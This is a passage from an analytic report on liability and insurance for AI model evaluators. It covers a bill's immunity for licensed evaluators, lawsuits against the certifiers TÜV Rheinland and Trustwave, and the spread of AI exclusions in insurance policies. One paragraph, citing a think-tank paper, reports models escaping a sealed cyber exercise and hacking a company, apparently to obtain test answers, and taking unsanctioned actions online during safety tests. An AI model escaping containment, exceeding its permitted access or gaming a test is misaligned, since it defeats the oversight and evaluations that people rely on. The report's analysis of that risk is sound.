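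Section 3(c) lists what the licensing rules for IVOs must cover, including conflicts of interest, sources of funding, methods, subcontractors and the technical qualifications of staff. The list does not include insurance, reserves or any other means of paying a claim. The official who writes the rules may add other requirements that are "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, and could argue that insurance is one of them.

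Section 5(q) makes a licensed IVO immune from all claims, under federal and state law, for losses that result from or relate to "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same two figures in its definition but grants no such immunity.

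The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other countermeasures in public health emergencies. Roughly, the IVO must have meant to do something wrongful, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the official guidance cannot have committed wilful misconduct.

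If a licensed IVO had made the evaluator's mistake in the hospital case, the immunity would probably not apply, because one death and a $20 million loss are far below the thresholds. The family could then sue for ordinary negligence. If the same attack had killed sixty patients, their families could sue the IVO only if they could prove wilful misconduct. Even with that proof, the hospital group could not sue the IVO for its financial losses.

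### What a licensed IVO would still have to insure

The immunity does not cover incidents below the thresholds, so an IVO remains fully exposed if an incident seriously injures 50 people or destroys $900 million of equipment. Removing the worst cases should make an insurer more willing to quote, but the largest remaining claim could still bankrupt any specialist evaluator many times over.

The boundary is also uncertain. The bill defines a catastrophic *risk*, but an attack that risked hundreds of deaths might kill only twelve people. The IVO would argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, while the families would argue that twelve deaths do not meet the threshold of more than 50. Lost income may cause a similar dispute, because the $1 billion threshold counts damage to property, which may not include lost sales. Until courts settle these points, a cautious insurer would price the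 policy as if the IVO might lose.

False alarms may be the most expensive gap. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. A provisional suspension can last up to 45 days, which would cost a developer earning $10 billion a year from the model about $1.2 billion. If the finding was careless and wrong, the immunity clause does not seem to cover the developer's claim, because no catastrophic risk materialised. The claim would still face difficulties, since the bill required the referral and the Secretary made the decision. Even so, the IVO would need to pay lawyers, and it would do well to negotiate a waiver in its contract.

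This gives an IVO a bad incentive, because nobody can sue it for negligently clearing a model that goes on to cause a catastrophe, but its richest client might sue it for negligently raising an alarm. The licensing rules create an opposing incentive. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. For a firm that only does verification, losing its licence would be about as bad as losing a large lawsuit.

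An IVO can also still insure against breach of confidence. The bill gives it access to a developer's unredacted records and systems. If a thief steals trade secrets from an IVO's poorly protected laptop, the developer can claim for the loss. The immunity would protect the IVO only from claims related to a catastrophe that followed the theft.

The immunity also does not cover ordinary disputes with the client, such as a claim that the IVO delivered its report late or used unqualified staff. It does not cover many claims from abroad either, because the clause applies to liability under US federal and state law. It would not stop a German court from hearing a German victim's claim under German law.

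Wilful misconduct is the only remaining ground for a claim after a catastrophe, and insurance would be of limited use because policies commonly exclude deliberate acts. An insurer might still pay for the defence until a court ruled. The bill limits those costs by delaying discovery, the expensive stage when each side must hand over documents, until the court has decided any motion to dismiss.

### Evaluators outside the immunity

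The immunity covers licensed IVOs, so it does not protect section 4(c) compliance auditors as such. These auditors examine a narrower question, but a claimant could still allege that a competent audit would have exposed the failure that led to a disaster. The bill does not require them to carry insurance either.

A company that holds an IVO licence might be protected even in its compliance work. The immunity depends on whether the company was licensed when it assessed the model, and it covers all claims over catastrophes involving that model. A company that both assessed a developer's model and audited the developer's compliance could argue that the clause also protects it from claims over the audit. Licensed companies would then pay less for insurance than unlicensed competitors.

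Capability testers are in a weaker position because they have no clear immunity unless they hold their own licence. Under the bill, developers are expected to use third parties to assess whether a model might exceed their risk thresholds, which is the kind of work METR and Apollo Research do. If a tester works as an IVO's subcontractor, section 5(d) requires it to "stand in the place of" the IVO and meet the same obligations. The tester could argue that this phrase also passes on the immunity, but the sentence is about duties, and section 5(q) requires a licence.

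The clause also does not mention employees. The senior person who signs an IVO's report certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material, and after a catastrophe the victims might sue that person instead of the organisation. A court might extend the immunity to staff, since otherwise plaintiffs could easily get around it. A sensible employee would still want to be named in an insurance policy before signing.

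The bill could increase these unprotected groups' need for insurance, because lawyers who cannot sue the IVO will look for someone else to sue. A tester with a $5 million policy is a more attractive target than an uninsured one.

### Immunity or insurance?

The best argument for immunity is that an evaluator's insurance could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A $10 million policy divided among sixty bereaved families would give each about $167,000, before legal costs. The families could still sue the developer, which has far more money and no comparable immunity under the bill. Without immunity, the threat of a billion-dollar claim could stop small, careful organisations from applying for licences. That would be a serious problem for a law that obliges the largest developers to hire an IVO. The bill requires a yearly government report on the number of IVOs and the barriers to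 entering the market, which reflects some concern about supply.

The best argument for insurance is that immunity removes a reason to be careful where mistakes do the most harm. Liability to third parties gives an IVO one of its few financial reasons not to favor the client that pays it, and an insurer that expected to share the losses would want to know how the tests were done. Some people would go further and have insurers verify safety themselves. The licensing rules are a partial substitute, but they depend on a government office noticing bad work, which it might do only after a disaster. Immunity would also leave victims with one less source of compensation if the developer became insolvent, which is quite possible after a loss of many billions. The vaccine law from which the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct set up a fund for people with serious injuries, but the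 Act has no such fund.

The argument for immunity is strongest for the largest losses and weak for the rest. The bill lets the family of one dead patient sue an IVO, and the argument doesn't explain why an IVO should get a licence if it has no means of paying them. Congress could require every IVO to carry, say, $25 million of cover and bar negligence claims above that amount. Small evaluators would then know the most they could lose, and victims of any accident would have something to claim. The bill also seems to leave states room to act, because it stops them from imposing new duties on AI developers in this area but doesn't mention duties on auditors. California could probably still require its registered auditors to have insurance, if insurers were willing to sell it to them.

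## What happened when certifiers in other fields were sued?

Hardly anyone has sued an AI evaluator yet, so the most useful evidence on how such a suit might go comes from lawsuits against certifiers in older fields. In Europe, thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, after a French manufacturer it had certified sold faulty breast implants. In the US, banks, a casino company and several insurers sued Trustwave, a security firm that checked how businesses protected card data. TÜV Rheinland has lost repeatedly in France, while nobody appears to have won damages from Trustwave in court.

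### The breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. Courthouse News reports that the silicone was intended for mattresses and that surgeons used the implants in some 300,000 operations across 65 countries. *PIP breast implants* (Ruiz y Trullols, Lory and Gill, 2020) gives an estimate of one million faulty implants sold. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the company shut down. Foo reported for Reuters that its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and a €75,000 fine.

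AP explains that the women brought their claims against TÜV Rheinland because PIP had gone bankrupt and could not pay damages. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making implants. The auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel, and they never inspected the company's business records or had an implant examined.

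Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have detected the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical device rules of the time required of a notified body. The EU court answered in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

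The EU judges held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take steps to ensure the manufacturer followed the rules (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The judges also accepted that a notified body's role is to protect the device's end users. They left national courts to decide whether a careless notified body owes those users damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

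### Different results in Germany and France

In June 2017 the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower court had found no warning sign that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland.

The same court was more sympathetic to a health insurer, AOK Bayern, which had spent about €50,000 on removing the implants of 27 women and sued TÜV Rheinland to get the money back. In February 2020 the judges held that a notified body that breaches its duties can owe damages to patients under German law, and they sent the case back to the lower court to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. German claimants still have to prove that the auditors missed a warning sign.

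The French courts took longer to decide. In 2013 a court in Toulon awarded about €5.7 million to some 1,700 women, but in 2015 an appeal court overturned the award, and the women faced having to repay the money. According to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018), France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, then overturned the appeal court's decision and ordered a retrial.

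The retrial in Paris ended in May 2021 with a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports that 2,700 women were due compensation and that the company still blamed others. The women's lawyer said they had been fighting for ten years, and the court had not yet set the amounts (The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants*).

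A larger group sued separately. In 2017 a Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants from 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. That comes to €60 million. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the same payment to each of more than 13,000 women, or about €39 million.

Those were interim payments, and the first full awards were several times larger. In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The women's lawyers called the decision a benchmark. If 13,000 women each received the average award, TÜV Rheinland would owe about €215 million.

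The Cour de cassation has since sided with the patients. In rulings of January and June 2024, it held that the certifier could be liable for not making surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). The next edition, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), still cites the same two rulings, so the French position looks fairly stable.

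French and German courts applied the same EU directive to the same eight visits by TÜV Rheinland, but disagreed about what counted as a warning sign. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the Aix judges thought TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. An auditor would see that mismatch only by comparing purchases with production, and the EU court had said that a notified body has no general duty to read business records. The French judges nevertheless thought the mismatch was too obvious to miss. In Schmitt's case, the German courts found nothing that should have made the auditors suspicious.

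A notified body under the AI Act could easily face the same split. If a certified face-recognition system harms people in ten countries, claimants may have some choice about where to sue, and they will prefer a country whose courts expect more of certifiers. An insurer that based the premium on the law of the body's home country would have set it too low.

It is unclear how much of the French awards TÜV Rheinland's insurers have paid. The rulings deal with what the certifier owes, and a liability insurer usually has little visible role in the case. If an ordinary €5 million policy had treated the missed fraud as a single mistake, as many policies would, 13,000 women would have received only about €385 each.

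### An insurance policy that stopped at the French border

The manufacturer, PIP, had liability insurance because French law required it. Several insurers had refused to cover PIP, so in 2005 a public body that can force insurers to accept customers ordered the company that later became Allianz to sell it a policy. The insurer proposed a clause limiting cover to harm that occurred in France, and the public body did not object.

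This left most patients unable to claim on the policy. A German woman known in court as RB, who received her implants in Germany in 2006, sued her doctor, TÜV Rheinland and Allianz. She argued that the clause breached the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality. *RB v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH, Allianz IARD SA* (2020), an opinion by an advocate general of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the dispute, which the court decided in June 2020.

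They ruled against her. According to the European Ombudsman's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case TÜV Rheinland LGA Products*, the ban did not apply because the situation fell outside the scope of EU law at the time. No EU rule regulated the insurance that a device manufacturer had to carry for harm to patients. The policy's clause depended on where the harm occurred, although several news reports said that only French victims could claim. A German operated on in Paris could have been covered, and a Frenchwoman operated on in Berlin probably was not.

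The same clause in an AI certifier's policy might be easier to challenge, because an EU rule, Article 31(9) of the AI Act, requires the certifier to be insured. A claimant could argue that cover limited to one country is not "appropriate" for a certificate that is valid in all 27 member states. However, the Act, unlike the current medical device rules, does not tie cover to the countries where a body works. Even if the argument succeeded, the insurer would not necessarily have to pay a claim that its policy excludes.

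### The card-security assessor

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. Approved private firms assess whether large businesses comply. This work resembles AI auditing more than an implant audit does, because the client pays the assessor to inspect a complicated computer system for a short time, and a criminal usually causes any later damage. Trustwave was one of the best-known assessors, and several kinds of claimants sued it.

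The shortest of these cases lasted a week. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target, two banks sued Target and Trustwave on 24 March 2014, alleging "upon information and belief" that Target had hired Trustwave to protect and monitor its systems. Trustwave's chief executive denied it, and both banks had withdrawn by 31 March, keeping the right to sue again, as Advisen's *Banks withdraw suit against Trustwave, Target* records. eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave* adds that the denial did not address whether Trustwave had audited Target against the card standard. The banks apparently sued without knowing what Trustwave had been hired to do. An evaluator that publishes the scope of its work can get out of a suit like that more easily.

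Affinity Gaming, which owned 11 casinos, sued Trustwave over a different service, investigating and stopping a 2013 breach of Affinity's systems. Affinity had chosen Trustwave from a short list supplied by its insurer. Trustwave finished the work in January 2014. According to Affinity's complaint, the accountancy firm Ernst & Young found the systems still infected three months later. Another security firm, Mandiant, then concluded that the intruders had been active before and after Trustwave declared the breach contained (SecurityWeek quotes the complaint). Trustwave disputed the allegations.

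In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity proceed with its claims against Trustwave for breach of contract and fraud but dismissed those for gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation (Trader, 2016, *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*). Affinity filed an amended complaint the next month (Mealey's, 2016). The case does not seem to have reached a verdict.

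The fraud claims rested on what Trustwave had allegedly told Affinity about its own skills and experience. This should worry evaluators who write ambitious sales material, because policies commonly exclude fraud. If a client responds to a bad evaluation by alleging that the evaluator lied about its competence, a claim that would have been insured can become uninsured.

### The insurers who wanted their money back

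Two more suits were subrogation claims by insurers that had already paid for a breach. The smaller one followed a breach of about two million card numbers at the payment processor Euronet. Euronet's insurer, National Union, covered the loss of roughly $6 million and sued Trustwave in 2014. JD Supra (2016) reports that a Delaware judge dismissed the claims that Trustwave had implicitly guaranteed its work would be accurate, partly because its contracts disclaimed any such guarantee. She let the insurer gather more evidence on other claims. The parties also disputed which Trustwave company had done which task, and whether the contract required disputes to be heard in Delaware or England.

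The larger suit concerned Heartland Payment Systems, another processor. In late December 2007 a hacker got into the office side of Heartland's network through a payroll application. Heartland spotted the intrusion within two days but did not remove all the malicious software. In April 2008 Trustwave reported that Heartland complied with the card standard. The software reached the payment side of the network by mid-May, and thieves eventually stole more than 88 million card numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* puts the cost to Heartland at over $148 million and reports that Visa later found eight violations of the standard.

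Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid their full limits of $20 million and $10 million. They did not demand the money from Trustwave until February 2018. Trustwave asked a Delaware court to rule that it owed nothing, and the insurers filed a malpractice suit in Illinois on 28 June 2018, as Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* describes.

In 2019 the Delaware court dismissed the insurers' claims for negligent misrepresentation, gross negligence and breach of contract because they had come too late. Only the indemnification claim survived. It relied on a promise in some of the contracts that Trustwave would cover what Heartland had to pay other people because of Trustwave's bad work. In March 2024 the Delaware Superior Court (2024) refused to decide that claim for either side without a trial. No verdict or settlement appears to have become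 public since.

Much of the dispute is about which contract applied to which task:

| Contract | Disputed work | Did Trustwave promise to indemnify Heartland? | Cap on what Trustwave would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Security scans in August and September 2007, according to Trustwave | No | Irrelevant without an indemnity |
| 2005 | The same scans, according to the insurers | Yes | None that Trustwave raised in court |
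| 2007 | The compliance report of April 2008 | Yes | The fees Heartland had paid, if the cap covers the indemnity |

One clause of the 2007 contract required Trustwave to cover "any" costs, but another limited its liability to its fees. The insurers put those fees at about $80,000, so Trustwave might owe either that amount or $30 million. The judge could not reconcile the clauses without evidence of what the companies had intended. A sentence stating whether the cap applied to the indemnity would have settled the question.

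The judge was otherwise sympathetic to liability caps. When the insurers argued that $80,000 was absurdly small next to the loss, he replied that Delaware courts had upheld limits of a few hundred dollars for home inspectors and alarm companies whose clients lost hundreds of thousands. He reasoned that without such limits, these firms would have to raise their prices dramatically or risk bankruptcy after one mistake. AI evaluators are in much the same position, so the reasoning should help them against a client or a client's insurer, whose rights are no better than the client's. It does not help them against injured strangers, such as the women who sued TÜV Rheinland.

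Trustwave's disclaimers gave it only limited protection. Its contract and report both warned that a finding of compliance did not make Heartland's systems secure, and the insurers' own expert agreed, testifying that "security is not a thing you can validate". But Trustwave had also promised to work "in a professional and workmanlike manner", and the judge would not let the warning cancel that promise. The insurers said that Trustwave had used an inexperienced assessor and overlooked connections, mentioned in its own report, between the two halves of the network. A court would probably treat a frontier evaluator's caveat that its tests may miss some capabilities similarly, giving it some weight as a description of the work but little as an excuse for doing it badly.

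Heartland's own conduct may yet protect Trustwave from liability. Heartland had to report any suspected breach, but it apparently described the December attack to the assessors as only a weakness it had found itself. Witnesses for both sides said that evidence of a break-in would have prompted a much more diligent review. Whether this excuses Trustwave is a question for trial. An evaluator would benefit from a similar contract term requiring the developer to disclose known incidents and earlier test results.

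Trustwave threw away its working papers after the other Heartland litigation ended in 2015, and the insurers asked the judge to assume that the papers would have hurt its defence. He refused because Trustwave had no obligation to keep them for more than three years in the absence of litigation and did not seem to have acted in bad faith. California's new rule for AI auditors requires them to keep records for ten years. Under that rule, Trustwave would still have had its papers from April 2008 when the insurers' demand arrived, about two months before the ten years ended.

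Insurers may bring more of these suits. In 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court let several insurers continue suing Blackbaud, a software supplier, to recover payments they had made to its customers after a data breach. Lawyers interviewed in Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle for Cyber Incident Recovery* expect suppliers to respond by limiting their liability, or the insurers' right to sue, in their contracts. Insurers would then read those contracts more carefully before selling a policy. An evaluator that asks a developer to waive such claims may therefore have to negotiate with the developer's insurer too.

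### How the card industry requires assessors to insure

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies set up to run the standard, makes insurance a condition of working as an assessor. Its rules of April 2008, the month of Trustwave's Heartland report, already had an appendix on insurance (PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS—Validation Requirements for QSAs* (2008)). Under the agreement in PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Qualification Requirements v4.0* (2021), an assessor's policies must meet minimum requirements on the amount of cover, the insurer, the exclusions and the excess for as long as the assessor is approved. The agreement refers to separate requirements for US and EU firms, and the council decides what counts as equivalent elsewhere.

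Article 31(9) of the AI Act specifies none of those points and requires only that the insurance be "appropriate". The card council can be more specific because it approves every assessor itself and can change its requirements without new legislation. With specific requirements, applicants know what insurance to buy, and the council can judge exclusions against a written standard.

The same agreement also requires an assessor to compensate the council and the card companies for third-party claims that arise from its negligence, and the agreement's general bar on claims for indirect losses does not limit this duty. Insurance may not cover it, because policies usually exclude liability taken on by contract. The assessor in the Heartland case faces a similar problem, because the negligence claims, which a policy is most likely to cover, are gone and a claim based on a contractual promise remains.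 Many exclusions make an exception where the insured would have been liable even without the contract, so an assessor's insurer might still pay. Evaluators should check for that exception before they sign an indemnity.

The demand also came late, so a claims-made policy in force in 2018 would have covered the disputed work only if Trustwave had kept a retroactive date from more than ten years earlier.

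### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The implant litigation is a better guide for notified bodies than for evaluators of frontier models. TÜV Rheinland's duties came from a directive meant to protect patients, and the courts relied on that purpose when they considered whether people who had no contract with the company could sue. Notified bodies under the AI Act will work under a similar law. No such statute governs a nonprofit that tests a frontier model at a developer's invitation, so a third party would first have to persuade a court that the nonprofit owed them a duty of care.

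Causation could also be harder to prove against a frontier evaluator. Trustwave argued that a better report would have changed nothing, because Heartland had known about the intrusion and failed to deal with it. The judge was unconvinced, because Heartland needed an assessor's approval to stay in business and was unlikely to have ignored the assessor's advice. A notified body has comparable power where the AI Act requires its certificate. But a frontier developer can usually release a model whatever an outside tester finds, so the tester's lawyers would argue that a better evaluation would not have prevented the release.

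In both older fields, claimants could also check the certifier's work against records or written requirements. The amount of gel PIP bought did not match the number of implants it made, and the payment card standard contains twelve sets of written requirements. Frontier AI evaluation has no settled standards, so carelessness is harder to prove, but a careful evaluator also has no official checklist to show the court.

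TÜV Rheinland became the main target because PIP had no money. Evaluators of the largest frontier developers are less likely to become the main target, because the developers would be the first defendants after an accident. These evaluators are probably more likely to be sued by the developer's insurer. The smaller companies that sell biometric systems in Europe are more like PIP. If one of them goes bankrupt after its product has injured people, its notified body may be the only solvent company left to sue.

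TÜV Rheinland employs many thousands of people and has stayed in business through more than a decade of litigation. The legal costs alone of a six-year, $30 million claim could put an evaluator the size of METR or Apollo Research out of business, even if the evaluator won.

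## Would policies sold today pay for an evaluator's mistake?

An evaluator's professional liability policy would probably pay at least part of a purely financial loss if it does not mention AI, and probably nothing if it has a broad AI exclusion. Such exclusions are spreading, though most of the standard wording is for a different kind of policy. Insurers also sell policies that expressly cover AI, but none of the better-known ones seems meant for people who test other companies' models.

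Insurance lawyers use the term "silent AI" for policies that cover AI losses only because they don't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that general liability, professional liability and cyber policies all absorbed AI losses this way for years. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies are still silent on AI, and that this could lead to disputes over E&O claims. An evaluator with a silent policy therefore has a reasonable case for cover, but may have to argue it after a loss.

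### The general liability exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints the wording of three of them:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and disparaging a company's products.
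- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that insures products already sold and jobs already finished.

All three apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and can create content or responses. Any frontier model fits that definition, but a face-recognition system, which a notified body might certify, may not unless a court decides that a match between two faces is a "response".

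CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 attach to general liability policies, which often exclude professional services already, so an evaluator would rarely have relied on such a policy to pay for a wrong report. The forms could still matter if an evaluator publishes a mistaken warning about a model and the developer sues for disparagement. General liability insurance sometimes covers that kind of claim, and either form could remove the cover.

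The exclusions could also matter if a model escapes during a test. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models broke out of a sealed cyber exercise in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute saw OpenAI and Anthropic models take unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. If a model escaped from an evaluator's exercise like this and wrecked a third party's machines, CG 40 47 would give the evaluator's general liability insurer a strong reason not to pay. Verisk has confirmed that it is drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

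### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion that is a much bigger problem for evaluators, because it is meant for E&O policies as well as policies that protect directors and pension trustees. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. Berkley does not pay for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of things connected with AI if a policy contains this exclusion.

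The list starts with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", and the wording adds "by any person or entity", so it doesn't matter who the user is. In the hospital case, a criminal used the model to shut down the network. That use alone would probably bring the claim within the exclusion, whatever the evaluator did or failed to do.

Several other items describe an evaluator's job rather well, although Berkley was presumably thinking of ordinary companies that use AI. The exclusion applies to claims over:

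- the insured's breach of any duty concerning the "detection, identification, or containment" of AI, which would include a test environment that leaks;
- the insured's "statements, disclosures, or representations concerning or relating to" AI, which describes every evaluation report;
- any request or legal requirement that the insured company "investigate, study, assess, monitor" or respond to the risks of AI, which describes most evaluation contracts.

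An evaluator could answer that the examples for the "statements" item all concern the insured company's own business, such as its plans for using AI. This suggests that the item was aimed at companies that mislead their investors about AI. But the insurer has good grounds to reply that the item isn't limited to those examples, because they follow the words "including but not limited to".

Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words, so the exclusion would also apply to a notified body's work under the Act.

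The National Law Review article, written by lawyers who act for policyholders, attacks the definition as too technical for brokers, claims handlers and judges to apply. That argument may help a retailer whose stock-control software might or might not count as AI, but it's not much use to an evaluator of frontier models, because those clearly count as AI.

Definitions of AI vary widely. *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation by the law firm DAC Beachcroft to the Lloyd's insurance market in London, lists several from legal and insurance bodies, including "a technology that is autonomous". If insurers' own wordings differ as much, an evaluator with three policies could have three different definitions of AI.

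### How common are AI exclusions?

The best figures count filings with regulators, not policies. US insurers generally have to file new policy wording with a state's insurance regulator. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

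A filing is "in force" here if it has taken effect in that state, whether or not any particular customer's policy contains the exclusion. One insurer that files the same form in forty states could account for forty records. The count includes some E&O filings but groups them with general liability and other common business policies.

Other figures have the same limitation. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and the news site The Information found that states had approved over 80% of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers concerned general liability. Insurers also don't always use approved exclusions. AIG obtained the right to use one but said it had no current plans to do so.

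Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through E&O policies too, but nobody seems to have published the share of E&O policies that contain one. It is also unclear how many Berkley customers have the absolute exclusion. The National Law Review article describes the clause as "intended for use", whereas Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, write that Berkley has applied it.

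The filings are a particularly poor guide to evaluators' own policies. AI evaluators are unusual businesses, and unusual businesses often buy cover from "surplus lines" insurers, which specialise in risks that ordinary insurers turn down. These insurers mostly don't have to file their wording.

An insurer can also reduce cover without adding an explicit AI exclusion. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that insurers sometimes narrow definitions or rewrite the base policy form instead. For example, an insurer could change "technology services" to "software development and support" at renewal, and an evaluator might not notice that model testing was no longer included.

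Insurers also face some pressure to cover AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, wants a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions. Brokers earn money when clients buy cover, so this is unsurprising. But insurers that exclude AI altogether may also lose customers, because nearly every business now uses it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding express AI cover while US insurers concentrate on exclusions.

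### Does the exclusion apply if the evaluator only examined the model?

Suppose an evaluator's E&O policy excludes losses "arising out of artificial intelligence" and has no other wording on AI. In the hospital case, the evaluator wrote an incorrect report on the model but did not build the model, release it or use it to attack anybody.

The insurer would argue that the loss could not have happened without AI. US courts often take "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, not that AI was the main cause. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert about CG 40 47, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is just one contributing factor. Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job and may lose cover for a later claim about that job. If the exclusion applies there, it would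 certainly apply to an attack carried out by an AI model.

The evaluator would argue that the claim arises out of a badly designed test. Fenwick supports this argument, saying that cover typically depends on the legal character of the claim, not on the technology involved. The hospital group is suing over careless professional work, which is what E&O insurance is for. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote them.

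The evaluator's best argument may be that the insurer's reading of the AI exclusion would leave it with almost no cover. If a policy covers "the evaluation of AI models" but excludes everything connected with AI, it could hardly ever pay a claim. Some US courts refuse to enforce an exclusion that makes cover illusory in this way. A specialist evaluator can make this argument much more easily than a large consultancy, whose policy still covers its tax advice and IT projects.

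An evaluator can't quite claim that it never used AI, which helps the insurer. It has to run a model to test it, often for weeks, and many evaluators also use AI to write tests and grade the answers. Francis-Pike and colleagues, summarising a report for the Lloyd's market, explain that an E&O insurer may accept the risk that a professional fails to spot an AI tool's error, but not the risk that the firm's own system fails. If an automated grader marked the hospital model's successful attacks as failures, the insurer could say that the cause was a faulty system rather than a careless person.

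No leading court case has settled these questions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks the first disputes over AI exclusions may arise under E&O and directors' policies. The likely result depends heavily on the exclusion's wording. An evaluator has a fair chance of being covered despite a short "arising out of" clause, particularly if its policy names AI testing as the insured service. Its chances look poor under Berkley's clause, because that exclusion expressly extends to other people's use of AI and the insured's own statements about it.

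### The bodily injury exclusion

Even an E&O policy with no AI exclusion may not pay the dead patient's family, because E&O policies commonly exclude bodily injury. The evaluator's general liability policy is unlikely to cover the claim either, especially if it now excludes generative AI as well as professional services.

CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that matches 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are listed as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. Cover for injury and physical damage caused by AI defects is available under general liability and product liability policies. That helps a company whose AI product hurts someone, but it's much less useful to an evaluator, whose only connection with the injury is a professional report.

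The exact wording of the exclusion matters. An exclusion for claims "for" bodily injury excludes the family's claim but not the hospital group's financial claim. If the wording is "arising out of" bodily injury, the insurer can also refuse to reimburse what the hospital group paid the family.

The property damage half of the exclusion could remove even more cover. Policies often define property damage to include the loss of use of physical property, even if nothing is broken. The attack left the hospital group unable to use its servers and scanners, and much of its $20 million loss followed from that. An insurer could therefore argue that the exclusion applies to most of the hospital group's claim too.

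This problem is easier to fix than the AI exclusion. Architects' and engineers' policies normally cover bodily injury, because a mistake in a drawing can make a building collapse. Some technology insurers also sell "contingent bodily injury" cover for injuries that result indirectly from a client's failed systems. An evaluator that tests models for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks should ask for similar cover, since the harms it looks for are mostly injuries and deaths.

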